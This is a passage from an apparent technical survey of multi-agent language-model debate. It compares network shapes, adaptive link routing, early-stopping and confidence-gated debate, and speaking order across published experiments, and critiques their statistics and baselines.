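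These percentages understate the difference between the networks, because the formula gives less weight to agents with many links. If changing any agent always flipped the result, the densest network would score 1/√5, or 0.45, and the chain 0.80. If the reported percentages are relative changes and all agents are equally likely to flip the result, removing the weights makes a planted mistake about 2.2 times as likely to change the outcome in the densest network as in the chain, and a planted right answer about twice as likely. So links seem to spread right and wrong answers almost equally well.

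The groups answered most accurately at moderate sparsity. Shen and colleagues explain this as a balance between blocking mistakes and letting insights through. This is plausible, but since both the benefit and the harm of communication grow with density, accuracy peaks in the middle only if the benefit comes mainly from the first few links and the harm mainly from the last few. A group's accuracy also depends on how often one agent is wrong among agents who are right, and how often the reverse happens. The planted answers don't show how often either occurs, because the researchers chose when to plant them. An agent told to be wrong may also argue differently from one that has made an honest mistake.

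"Moderate" also does not correspond to a density that a designer could copy. Agents in this experiment write in a fixed order and read only those before them, so six agents can have at most 15 links. By the definition of density used here, the "fully connected" network has a density of 1/2 and the chain 1/6. In Li's experiment, where links ran both ways, the intermediate density of 3/5 had the lowest accuracy in five of the seven rows. Shen's comparison supports a narrower conclusion, that a single bad agent does more damage in a dense network. In the same comparison, two methods for learning a network did no better than moderately sparse random links.

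### The same network with different models

*L-MAD*, the legal study from July 2026, puts different models into the same structure rather than comparing network shapes. Three agents, with roles such as judge and attorney, discuss whether articles of the Japanese Civil Code support a statement, and answer yes or no. In one version they continue until they agree, with a two-thirds majority as a fallback. In the other they discuss for a set number of rounds and then rank the answers. The table gives average accuracy over three years of questions, 264 in all.

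| Model | Vote among three independent answers | Discussion until agreement | Discussion, then a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1 | 64.5 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0 | 87.2 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.7 | 88.5 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.0 | 88.6 | 85.2 |

Discussion until agreement raised accuracy by almost 8 points with one model and lowered it by more than 8 with another, so the choice of model mattered far more than the choice between a ring and a full network did in Choi's averages. The paper attributes the differences between models to ability: the weakest model's agents endorse one another's mistakes, the middle two models' agents correct them, and the strongest model has little room to improve. This is a reasonable reading of the results, but they cover only four models, with one at each end of the ability range.

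The gains may not all come from communication. The agents in the discussion had expert roles, while the independent answers came from a model without them. The answers were also generated with very little randomness, so three independent attempts were probably nearly identical. A fairer baseline would have the same judge and attorneys vote without reading one another's answers.

Longer discussion did not help. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy tended to fall as the limit rose from one round to five, and to rise as the group grew from two agents to five. In one case, three agents judged the statement that a creditor holding pledged property pays its management costs unless the contract provides otherwise. All three correctly accepted it in round 1. In round 2, one objected that the article doesn't mention contracts, the others made the same objection, and the group ended up wrong. Average accuracy also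 fell between two and five rounds in Choi's fully connected and ring debates, so any advantage of the ring probably doesn't come from its agents talking for longer.

*L-MAD* reports that the discussions consistently struggled with roughly 17% to 24% of the legal questions. Most of the persistent failures were on questions that required legal knowledge missing from the text the agents received. Agents that share a model also share its gaps in knowledge, so changing which agents communicate is unlikely to help with these questions.

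### Agreement as evidence

*L-MAD* suggests treating disagreement among agents as a warning that the answer may be wrong. With mid-tier models, unanimous votes were right about 70% of the time and split votes 48%, so a system could send split cases to a human expert. How much to trust agreement depends on how the agents reached it, which *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* studies.

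That study tested 20 agents, made by combining four open models with five prompt styles, on five sets of questions. It compared no communication with a fully connected round, in which every agent reads all the others, and with a chain, a tree and a star. Each agent in the chain reads all the agents before it, not just the previous one, so the chain has half the links of the fully connected network. In the star, only the centre reads the others. The table shows how much the average agent's accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with the same agents answering alone.

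| Questions | Fully connected | Chain | Tree | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | +7.4 | +5.0 | +5.0 | 0.0 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +3.2 | +0.6 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) | +4.2 | +4.1 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | +5.9 | +5.7 | +2.6 | 0.0 |
| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | +2.8 | +2.4 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

Individual agents' accuracy rose most in the networks where they read the most from other agents. In Choi's experiment, by contrast, identical Qwen agents became much less accurate on mathematics once they read one another. The groups here mix models, so weaker agents can learn from stronger ones. The rise is also larger than the martingale theorem allows for agents who are all equally easy to persuade. But the study reports that the accuracy of the group's vote stayed fairly stable across networks, so the vote probably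 already captured much of what individual agents learned.

The paper also counts how often agents changed their answers in each direction, but these counts include changes that communication didn't cause. On common misconceptions, 25.6% of answers that were right without communication were wrong in the fully connected network, and 31.7% were wrong in the chain. The paper attributes these errors to communication. The figure for the star was 23.1%, though, and almost all the agents in a star read nothing, so their answers must have changed because the model gave a different answer when run again. Subtracting the star's figure leaves about 2.5 percentage points attributable to reading in the fully connected network and 8.6 in the chain.

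The same correction makes the benefits on school mathematics clearer. About 6% of right answers turned wrong in both the fully connected network and the star, but 54.7% of wrong answers turned right in the fully connected network, compared with 24.9% in the star. So reading corrected many mistakes on these problems and caused almost no new ones.

Communication also made agents more likely to fail together. For two agents with different models and prompts, the correlation between their results was about 0.35 without communication, 0.37 in the star, 0.42 in the tree, 0.47 in the fully connected network and 0.53 in the chain. Sharing a model added 0.10, while sharing a style of prompt added only 0.01. The correlation is likely higher in the chain than in the fully connected network because agents in the chain read answers from others who had already read earlier ones, so an early mistake can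 gain support. In the single fully connected round, every agent reads answers that were produced independently. The number of links can't explain the order, since the chain has half as many as the fully connected network.

Correlated errors do not always make a vote less trustworthy. A vote is well calibrated if, for example, answers with 70% of the votes are right 70% of the time. The average gap between vote share and accuracy was 14.6 percentage points in the fully connected network, 14.8 in the tree, 17.6 in the star, 18.0 without communication and 19.5 in the chain. When agents answer independently, the vote share often understates their accuracy. On school mathematics their wrong answers scatter, so an answer with less than half the votes can still be very likely to be right, and discussion moves more votes towards it. In the chain, votes on questions about common misconceptions often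 gathered around a wrong answer. The gaps varied so much between sets of questions, by about 16 points in the chain, that the overall ranking is uncertain. A threshold for trusting a vote should therefore come from tests on the same network and the same kind of question.

### Which results carry over to stronger models

The result that generalizes best across models is that debate over a ring is, on average, almost as accurate as debate over a fully connected network. It holds for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Designers who want to save tokens therefore have good reason to try a ring first, but it is worth testing on the actual task because rings lose accuracy on formal logic. There is much weaker evidence that a particular intermediate density is best.

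The differences between structures often shrink with stronger models. Qwen2.5-32B agents scored between 86.0% and 86.7% on a passage-completion task, whether they used a full network, a ring, a central agent or only a vote. In a smaller test by Choi and colleagues, three fully connected GPT-4 agents scored within two points of their independent vote on all four tasks. Some of this is a ceiling effect, since GPT-4's vote was already right on 99.7% of the arithmetic questions, leaving almost no room for improvement.

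Structure may still matter on hard questions, even if accuracy on easy ones is already near its ceiling. Stronger models may also be better at checking the solutions they read. If so, extra links would bring in more usable corrections, and denser networks could become more accurate than sparse ones. The legal results with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B are compatible with this, but that study never varied the links. Of the experiments here, the GPT-4o test on MathVista comes closest to testing the idea, because it compared four densities using a fairly capable model on questions the model often got wrong. It found no steady trend in either direction, but it used 100 questions and a model that is now far less capable than the best available.

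## Experiments on changing networks and on when to stop

In the fixed networks above, each agent reads the same neighbours in every round, whatever they write. A program can instead change the links during the debate.

Changing who reads whom between rounds can spread answers faster. In a ring of eight agents, an answer can reach five of them, including its author, after two rounds of reading. If each agent instead reads two peers drawn at random each round, the answer reaches an average of 6.2 agents, provided that readers pass on what they read. However, nobody reads a given agent in about one round in ten.

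Changing the network can also give agents more relevant answers to read. In the train-journey example, C read only wrong answers in round 2 because the ring gave it no link to A, which had the right one. A program that compared the answers could have linked C to A, and saved tokens by dropping links between agents that already agreed. But the program has no access to the correct answer, so it has to rely on a substitute such as an agent's confidence or past results. If the substitute is poor, the program may do no better than choosing peers at random.

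### Links learned in advance

Zhang and colleagues' AgentPrune method uses practice questions to determine which links to keep. It prunes links from one round to the next and within a round, where agents write in order and each agent reads what earlier agents wrote.

1. Each link in the starting network gets a score, which determines how likely the program is to use it.
2. The program draws several networks according to these scores, runs the agents on a practice question, and rewards each network for its result, for example with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
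3. It raises the scores of the links in the rewarded networks.
4. After a few repetitions, it deletes the lowest-scoring links all at once and uses the remaining network from then on.

With M sampled networks G₁ to G_M, step 3 moves the scores in the direction

(1/M) Σₖ φ(Gₖ) ∇ log p(Gₖ),

where φ is the reward and p(Gₖ) is the product of the scores of the links in that network. Suppose one network contains the links A→B and C→B and produces the right answer, while another contains A→B and D→B and produces a wrong one. The update raises A→B and C→B and leaves D→B alone. All the links in a successful network share the credit, even if only one of them mattered, so separating them takes many samples. AgentPrune learns from only 5 or 10 practice questions, although five fully connected agents have 20 links between rounds alone. To filter out noisy or malicious messages, the method also favours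 simple patterns of scores.

Zhang and colleagues tested groups of five GPT-4 agents on six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. AgentPrune, starting from full connections, averaged 89.7%, compared with 87.0% for ordinary debate and 86.6% for a network fully connected within each round. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of pruning, because AgentPrune's agents had links both within and between rounds, while each of the other groups had only one kind.

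Adding AgentPrune to two existing systems, AutoGen and GPTSwarm, gives a cleaner comparison. Accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +2.8 points, so the main benefit was that the systems used fewer tokens. Zhang and colleagues report savings of 28.1% to 72.8% in input tokens, but their token counts show a wider range. On school mathematics, the saving was 12% with AutoGen and 75% with GPTSwarm.

Pruning also helped against sabotage. When the researchers tampered with agents' role instructions, accuracy on MMLU fell from 83.1% to 78.4% in the fully connected network, but only from 84.7% to 83.9% with AgentPrune. A network learned in advance suits this problem because an agent with bad instructions is likely to be unreliable on the practice questions too.

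Ordinary groups may not need learned scores. In a preliminary test with four GPT-3.5 agents, removing 10% to 30% of the links at random raised performance on MMLU by up to 2.83%.

*G-Designer* (2024) describes a system that builds a new network for each question. It represents the agents and the question as lists of numbers and combines them with a simple starting network. A graph neural network, a model that learns from nodes and the links between them, scores the possible links. A further step turns those scores into the network used for the discussion. A medical question can get a different network from an algebra problem, but the system fixes the links before the agents write anything.

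### Links chosen during the debate

DyLAN, described in *A Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network for Task-Oriented Agent Collaboration* (2023), ranks the agents partway through, on average at the third step, and continues with a smaller team. It stops early once more than two thirds of the agents agree, which means three out of four. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, DyLAN scored 89.7% on programming, against 71.7% for a single agent, but 80.2% on MMLU, against 82.1% for the single agent.

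Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CortexDebate*, keep all the agents but choose new links in every round. They adapt a formula for trust between people from the consultancy McKinsey, and give the link from agent i to agent j the weight

W(i→j) = C × R × I / S.

C is credibility, which rises with the size of agent i's model and the amount of its training text. R is agent i's average confidence so far, and I is how much its replies have differed from agent j's. S is the number of times agent i has missed a chance to debate. Agent j reads only the agents whose weights are at least the average for its incoming links.

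Credibility (C) differs little between models of similar size. Two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters, both trained on 8 trillion tokens, have C values of 0.507 and 0.511. The example below treats C as equal and shows how agent E chooses whom to read in round 2.

| Agent | Confidence (R) | Difference from E (I) | Missed debates (S) | R × I / S | Does E read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.080 | No |
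| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.120 | Yes |
| C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.160 | Yes |
| D | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.050 | No |

The average is 0.1025, so E reads B and C. It doesn't read A, despite A's high confidence, because A's replies resemble E's own. Dividing by S favours agents that have already taken part often, which could entrench early favourites. The formula is also undefined in round 1, when no agent has missed a debate and S is zero.

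The experiments used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each and 100 questions from each of eight benchmarks. Debates ended when all agents agreed or after five rounds. An independent vote averaged 58.2%, and the debate versions scored as follows:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fully connected | 60.5 |
| Sparse, without the formula | 62.7 |
| Sparse, links chosen by agents' confidence in themselves | 62.1 |
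| Sparse, links chosen by agents' ratings of one another | 66.7 |
| Sparse, links chosen by the full formula | 69.4 |

Sparsity accounts for only 2.2 points of the 8.9-point gain over the fully connected network. The other 6.7 points come from choosing links by the formula. They amount to about 54 questions out of 800, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The formula also seems to have selected the better agents more often, even though it had no access to the right answers. On competition mathematics, Qwen and Llama were the most accurate agents in the fully connected network, at 54% and 51%. Under the formula, each took part in more than 11 debates per question, compared with 5.5 for Gemma, the least accurate agent at 45%.

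*PEAR* (Feng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) chooses links by a different rule and tests it on groups of five agents that debate for five rounds.

1. Every agent has an answer, its reasoning and a confidence from 1 to 5.
2. The program takes a fixed sparse network, in which each position reads two others, and considers different ways of assigning the agents to the positions.
3. It scores each arrangement and picks one at random, favouring those with high scores.
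4. Each agent writes a critique for each of its readers, who accept or reject it and revise their answers. The share of critiques accepted updates the writer's record of influence.

The score of an arrangement is

α_T T − α_I I − α_L L.

T is the share of links that run from a confident agent to an unsure one with a different answer. In a network with ten links, each such link adds 0.1 to T. I is the average past influence of the sending agents, and L penalizes senders with low confidence. The α values weight each part. The rule therefore sends confident objections to agents who may need them, while preventing one persuasive agent from dominating.

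The two penalties affect the choice only if some positions have more readers than others. In a two-way ring, every agent has two readers, so every arrangement gets the same penalties. The definition in *PEAR* specifies how many agents each agent reads, but not how many read it.

In the main results, PEAR averaged 74.8% across six models and four benchmarks, compared with 69.0% for both randomly chosen peers and a fully connected network, and 58.6% for an independent vote. It beat random peers in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark while using a similar number of tokens, about 32,300 per question. This is strong evidence for adaptive routing because the random baseline has the same number of links.

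The size of the gain is uncertain, though. The paper's text gives PEAR a lead of 8 to 9.5 points over the best fixed network on three benchmarks with Llama 3.1 8B, but its table shows a lead of 2 to 3 points. The independent vote's score also looks low. It was 82.0% on school mathematics with Qwen2.5-14B, while Choi and colleagues obtained 94.0% from a vote among agents on the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Poor prompts or misread answers may have lowered the vote's score, but that alone would not explain PEAR's lead over random peers.

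### A test against random peers

*Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, an experiment by researchers at the University of Liverpool, is the most direct challenge to complicated routing. The researchers put eight GPT-4o-mini agents in each debate and had every agent read two peers per round, regardless of how the program chose those peers. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks covering school science, school mathematics, academic subjects and graduate-level science.

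| Method | Rounds | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 14 | 76.27 | 57,250 |
| One fixed neighbour and one random peer | 14 | 77.07 | 57,520 |
| Two random peers | 14 | 76.87 | 57,380 |
| Routing guided by disagreement | 14 | 76.53 | 57,320 |
| AgentPrune-style learned links | 14 | 76.27 | 57,590 |
| Two random peers, fixed stop | 3 | 77.33 | 12,360 |
| Two random peers, stop when the majority is stable | Varies | 76.13 | 13,820 |
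| Two random peers, stop when disagreement is also low | Varies | 77.20 | 18,600 |

Stopping at round 3, after two rounds of reading, saved 78% of the tokens with no loss of average accuracy. No method of choosing peers made a comparable difference to token use or accuracy.

Two of the methods rely on a measure of disagreement that combines how divided the agents are with how many of them have just changed their answers. If p(y) is the share of the n agents giving answer y in round t, the measure is

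U(t) = H(t) / (2 ln n) + (share of agents that changed their answer) / 2,

where H(t) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y). U is 0 when all the agents agree and nobody has changed, and 1 when eight agents give eight different answers and all of them have just changed. Suppose five agents answer 205, two answer 245 and one answers 275. H is then 0.90, which contributes 0.22 to U. If two agents have changed since the previous round, U is 0.34, and if only one has, U is 0.28.

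When U is below one third, the disagreement-guided method uses a ring. Between one third and two thirds, it gives each agent one fixed neighbour and one random peer, and above two thirds, two random peers. The random peers are meant to bring in more distant opinions when the group is unsettled. But U would also be zero if all eight agents kept repeating the same mistake.

The stopping rule ends the debate when, for two rounds in a row, U is below one third and the majority answer is the same as in the round before. The first comparison is possible only in round 2, so the debate can't stop before round 3. The rule therefore never uses fewer rounds than the fixed stop, and its extra tokens are justified only if longer debate corrects the answers to enough hard questions. On average, it used 50% more tokens than the fixed stop and scored 0.13 points lower.

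The differences in accuracy are too small to rank the methods. The text reports five runs, but most of the printed averages and spreads fit three runs of 50 questions. If so, the 0.6-point difference between the ring and the random peers is about five answers out of 750. Variation between runs alone would give that difference a standard error of about 0.9 points. On GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, the same setting, with random peers and a stop at round 3, scored 43.3% in one set of runs and 48.7% in another.

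The researchers also repeated the main comparison on other models, using three of the benchmarks. In these runs, they took the round-3 results from the full debates, so both lengths share the same starting answers and early discussion. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Ring, 14 rounds | Random peers, 14 rounds | Random peers, stop at round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.0 | 74.4 | 77.1 |
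| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.8 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.9 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

The short debate did best with three of the four models, including the newest. But stopping early lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on school mathematics from 96.0% to 91.3%, so a designer should test a short limit on the intended model and task before relying on it. The main comparison has no row for the independent vote, so it doesn't show whether even two rounds of reading improved accuracy enough to justify the extra computation.

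### Debating only when an agent is unsure

A program can save more by skipping the debate altogether on questions that one agent probably answers correctly. Suppose agents are right on a share a of some group of questions before they debate. If debate corrects a share r of their wrong answers and spoils a share w of their right ones, accuracy changes by

(1 − a)r − aw.

If r is 25% and w is 10%, debate helps when initial accuracy is below 71% and hurts when it is above. So debating only the less certain answers can improve accuracy even if debating every question does not.

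*From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) reports this pattern in a task about how the parts of an argument relate. Debating every case improved 249 predictions and worsened 236. When the first prediction had a confidence margin above 0.8, 62% of the 49 changes were for the worse. The final system therefore debates only the 14% of cases in which its managing agent's confidence is lowest.

Eo, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Debate Only When Necessary*, use a similar gate in their system, DOWN. One agent answers, and the program averages the model's probabilities for the tokens in its reply. If the average exceeds a threshold between 0.7 and 0.9, the program keeps that answer. Otherwise, two more agents answer, all three revise after reading one another's answers, and the program takes the majority answer.

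LASE, the leader-based system from *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, judges the leader's confidence only from the tokens of its final answer. It asks a peer to criticise the answer if any of these tokens has a low probability or if the model's probability was spread over many alternatives. If the leader's confidence is still low after it revises the answer, another peer offers support, and the system may finally consult an expert agent.

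The table shows accuracy, with the average number of model calls (for DOWN, in the first three rows) or tokens (for LASE, in the last two) in brackets. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning.

| Questions and model | One agent | Independent vote | Debate on every question | Debate only when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step stories, GPT-4o-mini | 55.8% (1) | 55.9% (9) | 57.3% (6) | 57.1% (1.8) |
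| StrategyQA, GPT-4o-mini | 78.2% (1) | 79.5% (9) | 79.0% (6) | 80.8% (1.9) |
| StrategyQA, Qwen2.5-72B | 78.4% (1) | 77.3% (9) | 79.9% (6) | 77.7% (2.6) |
| Mixed competition problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.0% (700) | 86.4% (5,200) | 74.8% (11,800) | 87.2% (1,100) |
| Hardest competition problems, GPT-4.1-mini | 79.8% (1,600) | 84.7% (11,700) | 86.4% (29,100) | 86.6% (2,600) |

Both systems clearly use less computation than debating every question, but DOWN's gains in accuracy are doubtful. In a breakdown using Llama 3.1 8B on StrategyQA, answering without debate and debating every question both scored 70.74%, while DOWN scored 71.18%, a difference of one question in 229. With Llama 3.3 70B, DOWN averaged 1.07 calls per question. Since a question takes one call without debate and six with it, only about three questions can have gone to debate. Yet DOWN answered five more questions correctly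 than the single agent, so debate can't account for the whole gain.

DOWN's comparison with voting is also unfair, because Eo and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero, so the nine answers should be nearly identical. For the same reason, copies of one model don't start a debate with different answers.

LASE has better evidence for its gate. Among 2,000 answers to competition problems, those whose least likely answer token had a probability of at least 0.99 were right 85.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% for those with a token below 0.50. With the correction and damage rates in the example above, debate would lower accuracy by 4.9 points in the confident group and raise it by 7.2 points in the uncertain one. But 14.5% of the confident answers were wrong, and a gate based on confidence would not send them to debate.

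LASE also did slightly better than independent answers when both used a similar number of tokens. A majority vote over five LASE runs scored 88.0% with 5,400 tokens, compared with 86.4% for a vote over seven independent answers with 5,200, a difference of eight questions out of 500. However, the scoring may have problems. GPT-4.1-mini alone scored 79.8% on the hardest competition problems but only 73.0% on the mixed set, which should be easier.

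### The case for adaptive routing

Learned links had little chance to help in the Liverpool experiment. Its eight agents ran on the same model and had no lasting differences in ability, so there was no generally better agent to identify from practice questions. The experiment also adapted AgentPrune to use only links between rounds and to keep two peers per agent, which ruled out any savings from cutting more links. The original AgentPrune can also remove links within a round, and its agents have different roles.

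The disagreement-guided method was also limited because it chose only between three kinds of network, according to how divided the whole group was. Unlike CortexDebate and PEAR, it never picked a peer because of that peer's answer or confidence. The Liverpool results are therefore evidence against learning a fixed network for identical agents, and against changing the kind of network as disagreement rises and falls. They provide much less evidence about directing a particular objection to a particular agent.

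Adaptive routing can help most when the agents run on different models, because the differences in their abilities persist from one question to the next. Standard debate also seems more productive in such groups. Eo and colleagues found that, among final answers that differed from the initial one, 69% were corrections in mixed-model groups, compared with 40% to 50% in single-model groups. CortexDebate's large gain also came from a mixed group, and its links appear to have favoured the stronger agents.

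Simpler methods can also take advantage of a mixed group. If a designer knows which models are more accurate, a weighted vote can use that knowledge without any communication between agents. A convincing test would compare an adaptive router with random selection of peers, using the same mixed group, first answers and number of links, and stopping both at round 3. It would also compare both with a weighted vote. If the router did best, the gain would have to come from matching agents to the messages they need.

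## Experiments on speaking order

The topology determines whose messages an agent may read, and the schedule determines which of those messages have already been written when the agent writes its own. The table shows what three fully connected agents can read over two rounds. A1 is agent A's message in round 1, A2 is its message in round 2, and so on. Each agent sees the whole record of earlier messages, but the table leaves out the agent's own.

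| Message | Simultaneous: the agent has read | Sequential: the agent has read |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Nothing | Nothing |
| B1 | Nothing | A1 |
| C1 | Nothing | A1, B1 |
| A2 | B1, C1 | B1, C1 |
| B2 | A1, C1 | A1, C1, A2 |
| C2 | A1, B1 | A1, B1, A2, B2 |

Under the simultaneous schedule, all three agents answer independently in round 1, so researchers can score an independent vote without any extra runs. Under the sequential schedule, only A answers independently, and researchers have to run the agents separately to score that vote. However, messages travel faster under the sequential schedule. If B corrects a mistake by A, C reads the correction in round 1, but B and C also each read A's mistake before answering.

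Voting becomes slightly less accurate when agents lose their independence, even if they only count answers. In the counting model of Choi and colleagues, three agents with counts (3, 2) vote correctly 64.8% of the time when they answer separately. If each agent first adds the answers it has read to its counts, the vote is correct only 62.9% of the time, although each agent is still correct 60% of the time.

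### ChatEval's three schedules

Later experiments took much of their vocabulary for schedules from *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023). *ChatEval* describes three schedules. The debaters speak in turn in "one-by-one" and all write at once in "simultaneous talk", which is meant to remove the effect of speaking order. The third schedule adds a summariser to simultaneous talk.

Chan and colleagues compared the three using GPT-3.5 agents that judged which of two chatbot replies was better, on 80 questions with human verdicts. One-by-one debate agreed with the humans 60% of the time, the two simultaneous versions 55%, and a single agent 53.8%. The five-point gap between one-by-one and simultaneous debate amounts to four questions. One-by-one debate scored 62.5% in another test with apparently the same settings, so repeating the experiment changed its score by half as much as that gap.

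### Fixed order, random order and a coordinator

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran a fuller comparison in *Beyond Frameworks*, using GPT-4o agents on two tasks. In one, each agent holds a different part of a hospital patient's record, and the group predicts where the patient will go after discharge. In the other, each agent holds one sentence of evidence, and the group checks a factual claim. Without a coordinator, discussion ends when the agents agree or reach a round limit. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the average number of input tokens in brackets.

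| What agents see of the past | Schedule | Discharge | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last round in full | Simultaneous | 50.7 (25,663) | 49.3 (28,099) |
| | Fixed order | 57.8 (6,470) | 70.4 (13,361) |
| | Random order | 45.2 (9,531) | 68.8 (15,368) |
| Their own summaries and the last round | Simultaneous | 46.2 (52,400) | 81.4 (20,074) |
| | Fixed order | 59.8 (15,057) | 84.4 (14,600) |
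| | Random order | 46.7 (19,673) | 77.9 (13,125) |
| A coordinator's summary | Simultaneous | 46.2 (13,119) | 86.9 (2,111) |
| | Order set by the coordinator | 58.8 (4,867) | 85.4 (2,859) |

A fixed order beat a random one by about 13 points on the discharge task, which is surprising if order only introduces a bias that shuffling removes. This is probably because some agents were better informed than others. The agent holding the summary of the hospital stay was right 60.8% of the time alone, and the others between 33.7% and 41.2%. If the fixed order put the best-informed agent first, the others may have followed it. Discussions in a fixed order averaged 1.3 rounds when agents saw the last round in full, so most groups agreed after everyone had spoken once. No version of the discussion did better than the best-informed agent alone.

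Letting a coordinator choose the speakers mainly saved tokens. Compared with a fixed order and self-written summaries, it cut input tokens by 68% on the discharge task and 80% on fact-checking, while accuracy rose by one point on one task and fell by one point on the other. The coordinator also summarised the discussion, decided when to stop and picked the final answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing speakers. Even with a coordinator, groups scored 12.6 points lower on the discharge task when the chosen agents spoke simultaneously rather than in turn.

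Other systems give a coordinator different powers. In one protocol from *Automated Social Science* (2024), the coordinator reads the transcript after every message and names the next speaker, who cannot be the agent that just spoke. In another, every agent privately drafts a reply and the coordinator releases one of the drafts. *MASCOT* (2026) describes a trained director that names the speaker and writes instructions for the reply. Its training rewards coherent, varied and non-repetitive conversation, which need not lead to a right answer.

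### A strong agent first or last

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, isolated the effect of order by moving one agent. Each group has two agents on a weaker model and one on a stronger model. The strong agent speaks either before or after both weak agents. Each agent speaks once in each of four rounds and sees all earlier messages, and the majority answer in the last round is the group's answer. The researchers ran ten combinations of models on four multiple-choice benchmarks, with 798 questions in all, which gives 40 matched comparisons between the two orders.

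To measure influence, they also had each model answer every question alone. They kept only the questions, about 45% of the total, on which the strong and weak models gave different answers alone and the group ended on one of the two. The strong model's influence is the share of these questions on which the group ended on its answer. On the excluded questions, the models started in agreement or the group chose another answer, so the outcome cannot be attributed to either model.

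| Benchmark | Strong agent's influence (%), speaking last | Speaking first | Group accuracy (%), strong agent last | Strong agent first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 63.15 | 82.21 | 73.90 | 75.00 |
| GPQA Diamond | 53.63 | 74.75 | 58.59 | 60.71 |
| SuperGPQA (285 graduate subjects) | 45.23 | 81.06 | 49.30 | 53.95 |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra word problems) | 73.32 | 81.35 | 83.95 | 85.45 |
| Average | 58.83 | 79.84 | 66.43 | 68.78 |

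Speaking first raised the strong agent's influence in all 40 comparisons, by 21 points on average. Accuracy rose in 30 comparisons, fell in eight and stayed the same in two, for an average gain of 2.34 points. The effect of speaking order is much larger and more consistent than the effects of network shape in most of the experiments above.

The 21-point shift in influence came with an accuracy gain of only 2.34 points. About 45 of every 100 questions count towards influence, so the shift moves roughly nine of them from the weak side's answer to the strong agent's. This yields a net gain of only about two right answers because, on the other questions, both answers were wrong, or the weak side's answer was right often enough to cancel some of the gains.

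Speaking order affects influence most when the models are close in ability. When the strong agent spoke last, its influence rose by 0.90 points for every extra point by which its solo score exceeded the weak model's. The advantage of speaking first shrank by 0.39 points for each extra point. Xu and colleagues found no such trend in accuracy.

They call the effect a first-speaker bias, but the design can't separate the effect of speaking first from that of speaking before a majority exists. When the strong agent speaks last, it has already read two messages from copies of the same weak model, and those messages probably agree. Placing the strong agent between the weak ones would help separate the two effects. The ten model combinations are also less varied than their number suggests, because the strong agent always runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash.

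Both orders beat the strong model alone, which averaged 62.32%. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that weak agents contribute useful information. That is plausible, but the strong model had four turns in the debate and only one short attempt alone. A strong agent that revised its own answer three times would be a fairer baseline.

### Making the strong agent harder to persuade

A machine key is a small piece of metal that locks a wheel to its shaft. One question in the experiment was what determines the size of key to use, and the correct answer is the diameter of the shaft. The strong agent got this right when alone. In the debate, both weak agents first answered that it was the thickness of the key, and the strong agent agreed at once and never gave the correct answer.

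The researchers then told the strong agent to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and to resist changing its answer without strong counter-evidence. This time it answered "the diameter of the shaft" and objected that the thickness was a consequence of the choice. Both weak agents switched to its answer in round 2.

Xu and colleagues call this instruction low agreeableness, a term from personality psychology. They tested it and its opposite on each side, and the strong agent always spoke last. The table shows the average change in percentage points from debates without such instructions.

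| Instruction | Strong agent's influence | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent less agreeable | +9.55 | +1.64 |
| Strong agent more agreeable | −11.07 | −5.13 |
| Weak agents less agreeable | −4.84 | −2.42 |
| Weak agents more agreeable | +3.76 | −0.02 |

Making the strong agent less agreeable recovered almost half the influence it had lost by speaking last, and 70% of the lost accuracy. Also making the weak agents more agreeable raised the strong agent's influence further, from 68.38% to 71.43%, but lowered accuracy from 68.08% to 67.23%. Instructions to be more or less extraverted had no consistent effect on which agent prevailed, and mainly changed the length of the explanations.

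The benefit of making the stronger agent less agreeable may depend on the prompt's exact wording. The researchers repeated the test on one pair of models with a shorter prompt that named the trait without saying how to behave. With a less agreeable strong agent, the pair scored 74.17%, the best of the eight personality settings. But the same pair averages 74.43% across the benchmarks with no personality prompt, so the shorter prompt did not improve accuracy. This remedy also requires knowing which agent is stronger. A designer who knows that can let the stronger agent speak first instead, which gave slightly higher accuracy in the main experiment.

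### Position within the prompt

Simultaneous schedules don't remove order entirely, because the program still has to paste the messages into each prompt in some order. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who are not the AgentPrune team, varied only this order in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*. Ten identical, fully connected agents answered independently, read one another's answers once and revised. The researchers used the answer key to place the correct answers either first or last.

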